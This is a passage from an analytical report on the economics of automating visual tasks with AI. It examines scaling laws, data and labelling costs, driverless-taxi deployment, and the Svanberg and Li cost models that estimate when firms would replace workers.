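D is the number of examples, M is the model size, and the other letters are constants fitted to the task. Buying more data shrinks only the first term, so a firm that keeps the same small model eventually reaches a minimum error set by the second. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the formula to small models trained on part of the data, then used it to predict the error of larger ones. The predictions were good for both images and text. A firm could do the same with a cheap pilot, provided the full project uses the same kind of model and data.

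Thompson and colleagues answered the objection in their 2022 version. They argue that controlled experiments cover only the designs the experimenters try, and so miss designs that others invent. They also argue that many such experiments start with a good model and shrink it. If the small versions are especially bad, error appears to fall quickly as compute rises, even though making the good model larger might achieve little. In their extreme example, a model that became useless after losing a single calculation would seem to scale very well.

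One real example is NASNet, a family of image classifiers whose compute grew only as about the fifth power of performance. If that trend had continued, a NASNet with as much compute as one of the largest vision models would have reached 6.85% error, more than two percentage points better than the record, but nobody had built a NASNet that did. For EfficientNet, a family that stayed near the best available results at most sizes, compute grew as the 12.3 power of performance, almost the same as the 12.2 for the field as a whole.

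This is a good reason not to extend a controlled curve far beyond the models that produced it. It doesn't resolve the concern about rough compute figures or account for wrong labels, which matter most for the very accurate systems at the end of the historical record. Thompson and colleagues expected the field to show a better return on compute than single designs, because the field also benefits from new ideas, and were surprised to find the reverse in some cases.

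If the factory has a working system and wants to know how another 10,000 photographs would affect its accuracy, a controlled curve for that system is a better guide than the historical record. But if it needs an accuracy that no existing design has reached, the historical record suggests that scaling up alone may cost far more than the curve predicts.

### Driverless cars

Benchmarks record what it costs to train a model, but a firm also has to pay to deploy it. Driverless taxis are an expensive example. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It announced funding rounds of $5.6 billion in October 2024 and $16 billion in February 2026. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on a rival, Cruise, before it stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

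These sums paid for vehicles, sensors, maps, depots, permits and expansion into new cities as well as accuracy, and the totals don't separate them. The case therefore can't tell us how cost changes as errors fall, though it can show which problems remain after a company has spent billions and become safer than the people it replaces.

According to Waymo's own figures, its cars passed that mark some time ago. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2023) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.78 for human drivers, or 85% fewer. In November 2026, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* reported a newer company analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. The methods and the mix of roads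 differ, so the small change means little, but it is consistent with Waymo having spent much of its recent money on driving in more places at a similar level of safety.

Rare errors are also expensive to measure. At 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, a company has to drive about 240 million miles to record 100 crashes, which is only enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. If it halves the rate, it has to drive twice as many miles to measure the new rate equally well. The factory can measure its error rate more easily because it can test its system on stored photographs without shipping a bad part.

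The situations that still cause trouble are mostly unusual ones. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software after cars in Austin and elsewhere drove past stopped school buses. During a power cut in San Francisco that December, some of its cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the road. Fortune reported that California barred Waymo from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Later that month, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

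A low average crash rate was not enough to keep Waymo on the freeway, because the regulator acted on how the cars behaved in a particular kind of situation. Two cars can have the same crash rate even if one is much worse at roadworks. A firm may therefore have to meet several accuracy standards, and the strictest may concern the cases for which it has the fewest examples.

Waymo pays people to help with some of these cases. When a car's software can't reliably determine, for instance, which lane is open at a building site, it can send a request to a remote worker, who looks through the car's cameras and answers or suggests a path. The car still drives itself. Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That count excludes the people who clean, charge and retrieve the cars.

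This arrangement is cheap as long as the cars don't all need help at once. In the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but many sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. A firm that keeps people for the hard cases has to employ enough for the days when many requests arrive at once, or accept delays.

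Cruise relied on people more heavily. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that the company had about 1.5 operations workers for every car, and that they stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, replied that the cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time. He thought this was already so low that reducing it much further would save little money.

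## How much data, training and model size does one narrow task need?

Few firms need to beat a benchmark record. The metal-parts factory, for example, wants a pre-trained model to do one job on one production line. Both MIT automation models depend on an estimate of how much data, training and model size such a job needs. The earlier automation model uses a formula based mostly on published results and past projects, and the later one uses a controlled experiment.

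### A formula from past projects

The formula comes from *A Model for Estimating the Economic Costs of Computer Vision Systems* (Thompson, Fleming and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as the benchmark study. It was meant to let firms estimate the cost of a system before paying to train one. The team carried out 35 case studies with IBM's clients, but only 14 projects had enough detail to use. The team used eight to fit the formula and six to test it. Most of the data, 48 results, came from an earlier academic study of transfer learning, which means applying what a model learned from one set of images to another. All 48 were for semantic segmentation, where a system labels every pixel in a picture instead of the picture as a whole.

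For a pre-trained model, the formula is:

log10(error) = −0.813 − 0.123 × log10(D) + 0.609 × C + 0.622 × S

D is the number of examples. C is the complexity of the task compared with ImageNet's: 1 for a thousand equally common categories and about 0.1 for two. S is 1 for segmentation and 0 for classification. Solving for D gives:

D = 10^[(log10(error) + 0.813 − 0.609 × C − 0.622 × S) / (−0.123)]

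Error falls as a power law in the number of training examples, with an exponent of 0.123, so halving the error takes about 280 times as many examples. Svanberg and colleagues round the exponent to 0.12, which raises the figure to about 320. Without pre-training, the exponent is 0.070, and halving the error takes about 20,000 times as many examples.

Suppose half the factory's photographs show sound parts, half show defective ones, and the factory wants 95% accuracy. The logarithm of a 5% error is −1.30. With the rounded coefficients, the top of the fraction is −0.55. Dividing by −0.12 gives 4.6, so the factory needs 10^4.6, or about 40,000, photographs.

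| Accuracy on a two-class task | Examples, exponent 0.12 | Examples, exponent 0.123 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 124 | 104 |
| 95% | 40,000 | 29,000 |
| 97.5% | 13 million | 8 million |
| 99% | 27 billion | 14 billion |

The rounding alone raises the estimate for 97.5% by more than half, and the statistical uncertainty is much larger. Moving the main data coefficient by one standard error in either direction changes the amount of data needed to halve the error from 280 times the original amount to about 100 or 1,600 times.

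Sorting parts into more categories also costs more. To sort them into ten equally common types instead of two, the factory would need about 14 times as many photographs for the same error rate.

Thompson and colleagues turned the formula into a planning tool. In their example, a firm with 51,000 images wants 96.5% accuracy, and the tool recommends buying about 149,000 more images at 63 cents each. The formula predicts 95.9% accuracy with the existing images, so the firm would spend about $93,000 to gain 0.6 percentage points. The example also includes between $9,600 and $76,000 for training, but it assumes a price per calculation about a million times the one Svanberg and colleagues use. The data is therefore probably the only large expense.

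### Accuracy above 95%

Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge that none of the observations behind the formula had an accuracy above 95%. About 40% of the tasks in their study need more than that, so they had to extrapolate the curve for those tasks. The last two rows of the table above are also extrapolated.

Three of the six test projects did exceed 95%, which gives a rough check.

| Test project | Examples | Actual error | Predicted error |
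|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Scientific | 50,100 | 3% | 4% |
| Boston Scientific | 61,000 | 1% | 4% |
| IBM | 61,000 | 1% | 5% |
| Navtech | 3,000 | 6% | 8% |
| Navtech | 3,000 | 12% | 9% |
| Navtech | 3,000 | 45% | 10% |

The paper prints the last prediction as 1%, but its formula gives 10%. Both are far below the actual error. Thompson and colleagues consider the other five predictions approximately right, and in percentage points they are, but at high accuracy a few points make an enormous difference to the cost. The IBM project, whose complexity score is what two equally common classes would give, reached 1% error with 61,000 examples, while the formula would require 14 billion. Even if the actual error was just under 1.5% and the paper rounded it down, the formula would still require about 500 million.

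The Boston Scientific results are harder to interpret. If those tasks had two classes, their low complexity scores imply that the rarer class made up about 1.6% of the images. A system that always gave the more common answer would then have been wrong about 1.6% of the time, less often than one of the two real systems.

One successful project can't establish a new curve, but there are other reasons to think this one is too steep. The fit compares different tasks instead of adding data to a single task. If harder tasks tend to have larger image collections, the fit will understate the benefit of more data. In the previous section's controlled ImageNet experiment, nine times the data was enough to halve the error. The fit also combines two kinds of error: for classification, the share of wrong answers, and for segmentation, how poorly the predicted area overlaps the true one.

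The formula's treatment of pre-training is also odd. It gives a pre-trained model no advantage with a single example and a growing advantage as examples accumulate. One would expect the reverse, since a model that already recognises edges and textures should help most when there are few photographs to learn from.

### An experiment that varied all three inputs

The formula has no term for model size or length of training. Li and colleagues varied both, along with the amount of data and the number of classes. They pre-trained the Swin Transformer, a widely used type of image model, on 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They then fine-tuned it to tell apart 2, 10, 100 or 500 of the remaining categories, using between 13 and 1,300 examples per class. The models came in four sizes, from 7,300 to 87.8 million parameters. These choices made 80 settings, and the researchers measured cross-entropy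 loss 50 times in each, for a total of 4,000 measurements.

They fitted this law:

loss = n^(−0.15) × [α / (D/n)^a + β / T^b + σ / M^c − 0.296]

Here n is the number of classes, so D/n is the number of examples per class. T stands for training steps, which Li and colleagues approximate by the number of images the model processes, counting repeats. M is the number of parameters. The first three terms in the brackets are the loss that comes from having too little data, too little training and too small a model. The last is the error floor. The other values depend on the number of classes:

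| Term | 2 classes | 500 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | α = 0.40, a = 0.02 | α = 25, a = 0.44 |
| Training steps | β = 9.0, b = 0.40 | β = 2,960, b = 0.51 |
| Model size | σ = 71, c = 0.59 | σ = 391, c = 0.36 |

For a two-class task with 100,000 photographs, a million training steps and 5 million parameters, the data term is 0.32, the training term 0.04 and the size term 0.01. Subtracting 0.30 for the floor from their sum and multiplying by 0.90 for the number of classes gives a loss of about 0.06, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

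Li and colleagues use the law to calculate how much human work time the system would save, which they call the labour substitution ratio. They assume that the task isn't finished until the loss reaches zero. They then calculate elasticities, the percentage by which this saving rises when one input increases by 1%. The small bundle of inputs in the table has 25,000 images, 200,000 steps and 250,000 parameters, and the medium bundle is the one in the example above.

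| Task and inputs | Labour saved | Data | Training steps | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes, small | 80% | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| 2 classes, medium | 91% | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| 500 classes, small | 35% | 0.023 | 0.544 | 0.283 |
| 500 classes, medium | 75% | 0.006 | 0.112 | 0.045 |

For the two-class task with the small bundle of inputs, 10% more of every input would save only about 1% more labour. The 500-class task responds much more strongly at first, but its elasticities also fall sharply as the inputs grow. Li and colleagues found increasing returns in one case, the 1,000-class task with the small bundle. There, 1% more of every input saves about 5% more labour, because the system is barely better than guessing until it has enough of each. The next improvement can then cost less than the last, as with the S-shaped learning curves described earlier.

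The 500-class rows probably understate the effect of data. The published figures match the law only if D is the total number of images, but the law as written uses the number per class. With 200 images per class, the medium bundle would save about 60% of the labour instead of 75%. The elasticity of data would rise from 0.006 to about 0.11, close to the 0.14 for training steps. The small bundle's saving would fall from 35% to less than 10%.

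These elasticities also separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training steps, which a firm often increases together. If the factory doubles its photographs and shows each one to the model as many times as before, the number of training steps also doubles, so the benefit of the new photographs includes both effects.

*Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) also found that the amount of fine-tuning data had a comparatively modest effect. Across several image tasks, the amount of pre-training data mattered most, followed by model size. The factory may therefore gain more from choosing a better pre-trained model than from labelling more photographs, especially if somebody else has already paid for the pre-training.

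### Where the fitted law breaks down

For two classes, the data exponent is only 0.02, so halving the data term would take about a quadrillion times as many photographs. The negative floor cancels most of this nearly constant term. The fit can't reliably separate the term from the floor, so neither number means much alone.

The estimated floor is negative, which can't be literally true because cross-entropy loss can't go below zero. On a two-class task, the law predicts a loss of exactly zero with several million photographs, enough training and a large enough model, and a negative loss with more of each. The standard error of the floor is 0.173, so the true value could be zero or slightly positive, and the experiment can't show whether a firm would reach an error floor.

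The law also fails at the other extreme. Suppose the factory has just one photograph of a sound part and one of a defective part, and trains a 5-million-parameter model on them for a million steps. The law predicts a loss of about 0.13, which corresponds to more than 95% accuracy in Li and colleagues' conversion. But the model would memorise the two photographs and learn very little about other parts. The law has no term for such overfitting, so the predicted loss falls with every step, no matter how often the model sees the same images.

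Li and colleagues say the law shouldn't be extended far beyond the range they tested and common settings like it. But the elasticities for two-class tasks assume 25,000 and 100,000 images, while the two-class experiments used at most 2,600. This is a serious gap, because they find that most of the vision tasks people do at work involve fewer than ten classes. Earlier research found data exponents between 0.40 and 1.10 on image collections. Li and colleagues describe their exponents as broadly consistent with that research, which holds for their 500-class tasks but not for ten classes, where the exponent is only 0.14.

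The 4,000 measurements may also contain less information than they appear to. Li and colleagues describe the 50 observations of each setting as independent repetitions but label them with T, the symbol for training steps, so they may be 50 readings from the same training run. The law explains 96% of the variation in the measurements held back for testing, but this is weaker evidence for the law if those measurements came from the same runs as the ones used for fitting. The new categories also came from the same collection as the pre-training images, so the task was probably easier than adapting a model to close-ups of machined metal.

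It isn't certain which law the automation estimates use. An appendix describes the code with a different formula, in which the sum of the terms is an exponent and the loss can never reach zero. The two formulas could give quite different costs at high accuracy, where the choice between partial and full automation depends on them.

The older formula predicts that 97.5% accuracy on a two-class task takes 13 million photographs, while the newer one, taken literally, predicts that it takes almost none. A small pilot with the factory's own photographs would be a better guide for its budget than either formula.

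### Replacing one input with another

If photographs are expensive, a firm might try to make up for a shortage by training longer or using a larger model. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily it can do this. At zero, the firm has to use two inputs in fixed proportions. The higher the value, the more easily it can replace one with the other.

Li and colleagues report elasticities of substitution of 0.98 between data and either of the other inputs for two-class tasks, falling to about 0.69 for tasks with 500 classes. The elasticity between training steps and model size stays close to 0.7. They conclude that a firm with a simple task has a lot of freedom to substitute one input for another, while one with a complex task has to increase all three together.

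The values for simple tasks appear too high, because the formula in the appendix raises the inputs to positive powers where the fitted law has negative ones. Correcting this gives about 0.88 between data and steps, and 0.75 between data and model size. For 500 classes, every pair is around 0.7. Complex tasks are still somewhat less flexible, but the difference is smaller than in the published figures.

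Li and colleagues also say that with an elasticity near one, a firm can offset a 1% cut in training steps with about 1% more data, but that doesn't follow. The elasticity of substitution describes how quickly the rate at which data can replace steps changes as the firm changes its mix of the two, not the rate itself. By their own estimates for the medium two-class bundle, steps contribute more than twice as much as data, so offsetting a 1% cut in steps takes about 2.3% more photographs.

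Under the fitted law, halving the number of training steps for that task would require about seven times as many photographs to compensate, and halving the model size would require about twice as many. With 500 classes, it would take about 4 times and 1.6 times as many. Since computing time is usually much cheaper than people's time, the factory would normally do better to train for longer than to label seven times as many photographs. But it can't keep extending the training indefinitely, because at some point the model starts to memorise the photographs.

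### What a labelled example costs

Photographs are cheap once the factory has a camera above the conveyor belt, but deciding what each one shows is expensive. Li and colleagues calculate the cost of labelling a photograph as the wages a worker earns while judging it, multiplied by eight because they assume eight independent judgements per photograph. They take the figure of eight from the way researchers labelled well-known image collections.

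An inspector who earns $30 an hour and needs five seconds per part costs about 4 cents per photograph. Using eight inspectors per photograph raises that to 33 cents, so 10,000 photographs cost $3,300 instead of about $420.

The extra opinions remove careless mistakes. Suppose each inspector mislabels 5% of photographs at random. With one inspector, 500 of the 10,000 labels would be wrong. With eight, at least half the inspectors would be wrong on only about four photographs. Extra opinions help less when a scratch is so faint that most people misjudge it, because the inspectors' mistakes are then no longer independent. A factory that accepts 5% error may manage with one opinion per photograph, but a factory that wants 1% will need several.

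Collecting data repeatedly adds even more to the cost. Li and colleagues' standard price of $6.19 per example covers five years in which the firm replaces all its data six times a year. After discounting future costs, that equals buying the data about 28 times, so a single round costs about 22 cents per example. If its parts and lighting rarely change, the factory could save far more by collecting new data less often than by using fewer labellers.

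Svanberg and colleagues instead estimated prices by surveying people who knew each job. They asked whether anyone already recorded the images and the outcomes and, if not, how expensive it would be to start, then converted the answers into dollars. An example costs nothing if the firm already has both, while the average for the most expensive tasks was about $21. For comparison, a doctor who earns $100 an hour and takes ten minutes to diagnose an X-ray costs about $17 per image, so eight such opinions would cost $133.

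The amount of data is also a poor measure of its value. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that two datasets of the same size can differ greatly in variety, repetition, quality and relevance to the task. Choosing varied photographs instead of consecutive ones from the production line takes extra work, but the model then learns more from each label.

The price of training is less clear. Li and colleagues list a chip that performs 4 trillion calculations an hour, while Svanberg and colleagues rate the same chip at 4 trillion a second. If the later model used the hourly figure, training would look 3,600 times too expensive compared with data. The published price of training doesn't match either figure, so the balance between labelling and computing costs in the model is uncertain.

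### Fine-tuning language models

Li and colleagues expect their argument to apply to language models too, because these also show diminishing returns. Research on fine-tuning supports the general pattern, but it hasn't produced a single formula that a firm could use.

*Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) fine-tuned models from three families (Qwen, OPT and Llama) and fitted a power law in training compute, plus an error floor, to their error. The estimated floors were close to zero, and the difference from zero was within the uncertainty. The paper's own method, which saves memory by training a small network alongside the language model, reached about the same accuracy for the same compute as QLoRA, a popular low-memory method of fine-tuning. Its error also fell at a similar rate. A method that needs less memory can therefore let a firm use cheaper hardware without making the last few errors easier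 to remove.

Lagasse, Kierans and colleagues (2025), in *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning*, proposed a different law:

accuracy = A × V^β × M^γ + E

V is the number of examples multiplied by their average length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. M is model size, and the other letters are constants. This formula multiplies the terms for data and model size, whereas Li and colleagues add them. A firm can therefore make up for any shortage of data with a large enough model, which isn't possible under Li and colleagues' formula because the data term remains however large the model is.

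In the experiments, the mix of examples also affected how much the model learned from a given number of tokens. A firm could get different results from many short customer questions than from a few long conversations, even if both sets contain the same number of tokens. The formula can't predict which is better, because V is only the total number of tokens.

Repetition also causes problems for language models. Firms often have few examples of their own and train on them several times. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), on fine-tuning language models for search, notes that earlier scaling laws in its field assume the model sees each example only once. Such laws can't predict when overfitting will begin or how low the loss can go.

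Pre-training makes it even harder to compare firms. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment that measured the value of pre-training in units of task data. The researchers fine-tuned models pre-trained on ordinary text to work with Python, then calculated how much more Python code a model without pre-training would have needed to do equally well. If a firm's task resembles the pre-training data, the model has already learned much of what it needs, but a firm with unusual documents has to supply more data itself. The survey concludes that the best way to fine-tune depends on the task and the data.

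A developer's published pre-training loss figures do not reliably predict how well a model will perform a particular task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that, after suitable transformation, a simple linear relationship between loss and task performance fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. A firm that wants to know whether the next, larger model will meet its required accuracy will usually have to test it on its own examples.

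## When does a firm replace workers with a system just as accurate?

Predicting whether a firm will automate a task requires comparing the cost of an accurate enough system with the wages it would save. Earlier forecasts mostly measured "AI exposure", which is how closely a task resembles things AI can do. Exposure is a poor guide to what firms will choose, because a system that is possible to build can still cost more than the workers. Svanberg and colleagues built the first model that estimates a system's cost from the accuracy required and then uses that cost to predict the firm's decision. They applied it to visual tasks across the US economy and found that only 23% of the pay for those tasks goes to work that firms would save money by automating.

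### Choosing the tasks and asking the workers

The tasks come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes almost 20,000 tasks and links them to broader work activities. Svanberg and colleagues picked 190 activities that computer vision might take over, checked the 1,922 matching entries by hand and kept 420 vision tasks, 414 of which exist in non-farm businesses. They left out tasks that need a far more complex system than a camera and a classifier, such as flying an aircraft, and judgements whose standards change every time, such as how costumes look under the lights of a new stage production. They also left out gauge reading, because a gauge can send its reading digitally.

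The researchers surveyed people about the accuracy each task required and averaged the answers, about nine per task. For 33 tasks they found nobody familiar with the work, so they used the average of the other tasks, 92% accuracy. Respondents couldn't reliably describe how complex a task was, so the researchers estimated the number of categories themselves.

### Five years of costs against five years of wages

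The comparison covers five years, the lifespan that US government statisticians assume for custom software. The cost of the system is:

C_system = C_build + C_data + C_train + sum over t = 0 to 4 of [(C_upkeep + K × C_data) / 1.05^t + (C_run + K × C_train) / (1.05 × 1.22)^t]

The firm first pays engineers to build the system, buys labelled examples and trains the model. Every year after that, it pays for upkeep, running the system and K rounds of retraining with fresh data (one round in the main case). In the formula, 1.05 discounts later payments at 5% a year, and 1.22 allows for falling computing prices.

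The cost of the workers is:

C_workers = sum over t = 0 to 4 of [w × r × v × n / 1.05^t]

Here w is the annual wage, r (1.449) accounts for benefits and other employment costs, v is the task's share of the job, and n is the number of people in the firm who do it. The firm automates if C_system is less than C_workers.

Engineering is the largest cost of automating an undemanding task. Svanberg and colleagues assume $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it, or about $2.9 million over five years after discounting. Both figures come from a single IBM project to forecast a series of numbers over time, not to classify images. Svanberg and colleagues apply the same amounts to every task, so in their model checking flour takes as much engineering as checking X-rays. Li and colleagues kept these figures in the later model, adjusting them only for wage growth.

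In this model, almost all the cost of higher accuracy comes from labelled data, and computing adds very little. Running the system costs at most 40 cents for each hour of human work it replaces. The training formula puts the cost of training on a million photographs, each shown to the network 50 times, at about $1.20. That estimate is too low, because the formula counts each parameter once, while the network reuses some of them many times across a picture. But even a training cost a hundred times higher would barely change the total.

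### Minimum viable scale

Because the engineering cost is fixed, the average cost of automated work falls as deployment scale grows, while the average cost of human work hardly changes. The scale at which the two costs are equal is the minimum viable scale, and a firm below it does better to keep its workers.

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking that ingredients haven't spoiled makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so a camera system could save about $14,000 a year. Engineering the system would cost about $631,000 a year, not including the cost of photographs. The bakery would need around 220 bakers for the savings to cover the engineering, or 150 if the savings include benefits and other employment costs.

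The metal-parts factory comes much closer. It inspects 10 million parts a year for $417,000, or about $1.9 million over five years after discounting. The table applies the 2024 model to this factory, assuming that a labelled photograph costs 4 cents, the cost of having one inspector judge it. The numbers of photographs come from the steep formula based on past projects, and the numbers for accuracy above 95% are extrapolated.

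| Required accuracy | Photographs | Data over five years | Whole system over five years | Minimum viable scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40,000 | $9,000 | $2.9 million | 15 million parts a year |
| 96% | 260,000 | $59,000 | $2.9 million | 16 million |
| 97% | 2.8 million | $650,000 | $3.5 million | 19 million |
| 97.5% | 13 million | $3 million | $5.9 million | 31 million |
| 98% | 82 million | $19 million | $22 million | 117 million |

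At 95% or 96% accuracy, engineering costs make the factory too small to automate the task, and the cost of accuracy hardly matters. Above 97%, data becomes the main cost, and one more percentage point of accuracy multiplies the minimum viable scale by six. If data costs rise more slowly with accuracy than the formula implies, as they appear to in some of the IBM projects, the minimum viable scale would stay near 15 million parts up to a much higher accuracy.

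### Why only systems that match the workers?

Svanberg and colleagues consider only systems as capable as the people they would replace, a kind of automation that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson has called the "Turing Trap". If the system and the worker do equally good work, the firm only has to compare their costs. They rule out worse systems because, they argue, a firm would dismiss a worker who performed that badly. A worse system could still do part of the task, but they left partial automation to their later work.

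Systems more accurate than workers already exist for some tasks, and Svanberg and colleagues don't deny this. If a more accurate system and one only as accurate as workers are both worth buying, a model that considers only the equally accurate system still correctly predicts that the firm will automate. The prediction fails only if the more accurate system becomes worth buying first. Svanberg and colleagues think this will be rare because costs rise so quickly with accuracy, and Li and colleagues repeat the argument.

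Firms sometimes replace workers with less capable systems. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, turned to chatbots for customer service because they were cheaper. Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had come to think that Klarna had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality". The company was hiring freelance service agents and planned to invest in human support, though it still wasn't replacing most employees who left. This change fits the view that inferior systems don't last as replacements, but a forecast that counts only systems as accurate as workers would miss any jobs lost in the meantime.

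The 23% figure may also be too high because the survey asked for the worst error rate a firm would tolerate, while the comparison uses the wages of all workers. Suppose a barely acceptable inspector misjudges 8% of parts and a typical one misjudges 4%. A system with 8% error would count as equally accurate but would double the factory's mistakes. Matching the typical inspector would take about 320 times as many photographs under the same data formula.

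The argument about better systems is weakest when engineering makes up most of the cost. In the table, a 95% accurate system costs $2.9 million over five years, and raising its accuracy to 96% adds about $50,000. At 10 million parts a year, that improvement prevents 100,000 mistakes annually. If each mistake costs the factory more than about $2.30, the 96% system would pay for itself even though the 95% system would not. The factory would then adopt the better system first, which Svanberg and colleagues consider unlikely. Their argument is much stronger above 97%, where each further step in accuracy costs millions.

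Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes CheXNet, a free model from 2017 that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Demand for radiologists has since reached a record high. Equal accuracy, even at almost no cost, may therefore not be enough for a hospital to do without the person. This doesn't refute a model that treats each task separately, because detecting pneumonia is only one of the many decisions a radiologist makes. Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge that they match systems to workers only on "headline capabilities", which leaves out other differences. For example, a camera system can easily cover an extra factory shift, while an inspector can do other work when the line is slow.

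### How much work is worth automating?

In US non-farm businesses, 36% of jobs include at least one vision task, but only 8% include one that the employer would save money by automating. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of all pay, and the ones worth automating account for about 0.4%.

Most firms are too small to profitably automate most of their vision work. The median employee works in a firm with 500 to 749 people, where almost no vision task is worth automating. A firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Even a firm the size of Walmart, with 1.6 million US employees, would leave 15% of that work to people.

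These results depend on how many people in each firm do the same job, which no public data shows. Svanberg and colleagues assume that each site has about ten occupations, with workers split equally among them, and that firms with many sites have more occupations. A haulage company employs far more drivers than accountants, so the assumption understates how many people do a specialised firm's main job. They calculate that even if every firm had only one occupation, the value of automating a task would rise no more than tenfold.

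| Assumptions | Share of vision-task pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| Main case, one system per firm | 23% |
| System worth twice as much as the worker | 30% |
| Any single cost assumption relaxed | 33% at most |
| Free data, free computing, small engineering team | 49% |
| One system per task for the whole economy | 88% |

Doubling the value of the system has nearly the same effect on the decision as halving its cost, and adds only seven percentage points to the share. Svanberg and colleagues find throughout that costs have to fall exponentially for the share to rise linearly. This is because the value of tasks to firms varies enormously. Some small firms wouldn't save money with a $1,000 system, while a few tasks in very large firms would justify spending more than $100 million.

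When they relaxed one cost assumption at a time, the share worth automating never exceeded 33%. They cut engineering costs to a fifth, halved the price of data, lengthened the system's life to ten years, dropped retraining, and lowered the price of computing and the complexity of the tasks. They also squared the required accuracy. For a task that required 92%, this lowers the requirement to about 85%, allows almost twice as many mistakes, and cuts the data needed by a factor of about 230.

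The 49% result, from the "bare-bones" case, is the most informative about accuracy. In this case, the firm pays only for two part-time engineers and a little of an expert's time, at $165,000 to build the system and $122,840 a year to maintain it. The five-year total is about $720,000, more than three quarters of it for maintenance. The metal-parts factory would automate at this cost, but the bakery would still need about 55 bakers for automation to be worthwhile, counting wages alone.

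In that case accuracy costs nothing, but tasks that account for 51% of vision-task pay are still not worth automating. The engineering alone would cost a firm more than automating them would save, so a cheaper way to remove the last few errors would not change its decision.

At a fifth of the standard cost, engineering comes to about $570,000 over five years, which is less than in the bare-bones case. But firms still have to buy data, and the tasks worth automating account for at most 33% of vision-task pay, instead of 49%. The cost of reaching the required accuracy therefore blocks automation for at least 16% of that pay, even when engineering is cheap.

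This helps reconcile the 2024 results with an earlier version of the research, *The Economic Advantage of Computer Vision Over Human Labor* (Svanberg, 2023), which named data as the main driver of development costs. Data can make up most of the total cost because a few demanding tasks need enormous amounts of it, but engineering costs still determine whether automation is worthwhile for a small firm that needs only modest accuracy.

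### One system for many firms

A supplier could reach the minimum viable scale by selling the same system to many firms. If one system did each task for the whole economy, automation would be worthwhile for tasks that account for 88% of vision-task pay. Sharing a system among firms in the same narrow industry would achieve most of that gain.

Engineering costs can hardly explain the remaining 12%. At $631,000 a year for each of 414 tasks, they would total about $260 million nationally, a fraction of 1% of what US employers pay for vision tasks. The obstacle must be the cost of the data needed for accuracy. At the national scale, the shape of the accuracy curve matters for nearly all the work people still do, whereas within single firms engineering costs block automation of most of it.

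Svanberg and colleagues doubt that suppliers will get near 88% soon. A system that finds broken bones on X-rays may not find tumours on ultrasound scans, even though O*NET puts both under one task. Selling to thousands of separate firms is slow and expensive, and the firms that hold the training images may refuse to share them. Brookings adds that the estimate assumes competitive prices. High fixed costs could leave a market with one supplier, which could charge customers nearly as much as their workers cost.

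### How reliable are the estimates?

For the roughly 40% of tasks where they had to extrapolate the data formula, Svanberg and colleagues tried two other published scaling laws. In their main results they report no substantial change, but in their discussion of limitations they write that the choice of law can have more substantial effects. The 23% and 88% results depend on this choice, but the 49% result doesn't because it leaves out data costs.

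The survey answers may be just as uncertain. Svanberg and colleagues warn that workers may have only a vague idea of how often mistakes are acceptable, and may count mistakes from other parts of the job. Small errors in their answers can greatly change how much data a firm needs. If one person says that an inspector may misjudge 2% of parts and another says 8%, the average is 5%, and the factory needs 40,000 photographs. It needs 82 million if the first person is right and about 800 if the second is.

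Svanberg and colleagues also checked their measures against unemployment between 2010 and 2020. An occupation's exposure to computer vision and how close it was to being worth automating together explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk across occupations, months and states. The best of the earlier measures explained 10.7%, and most explained less than 3%. This is weak support for the cost model. Vision tasks make up such a small share of pay that automating them can't have caused much of that unemployment, so the measures may reflect other features of the same occupations.

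## When is it cheaper to automate only part of a task?

The 2024 model gives a firm two choices: keep its workers, or replace them with a system exactly as accurate as they are. Li and colleagues add a third. The firm can build a less accurate system, let it do some of the work and pay people for the rest. It picks the accuracy that makes its total cost lowest, where:

total cost = W × (1 − δ × r) + κ

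The firm would pay people W to do the whole task, and a camera could do a share δ of it. The system costs κ and saves a share r, the labour substitution ratio, of the work time on that part. Greater accuracy raises r, which cuts the wage bill, but it also raises κ.

To estimate δ, Li and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to weigh the visual part of each task against the rest, and five researchers reviewed its answers. Looking makes up 80% of the truck driver's vehicle check, for example. Inspection in the metal-parts factory is entirely visual, so δ is 1.

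### From accuracy to time saved

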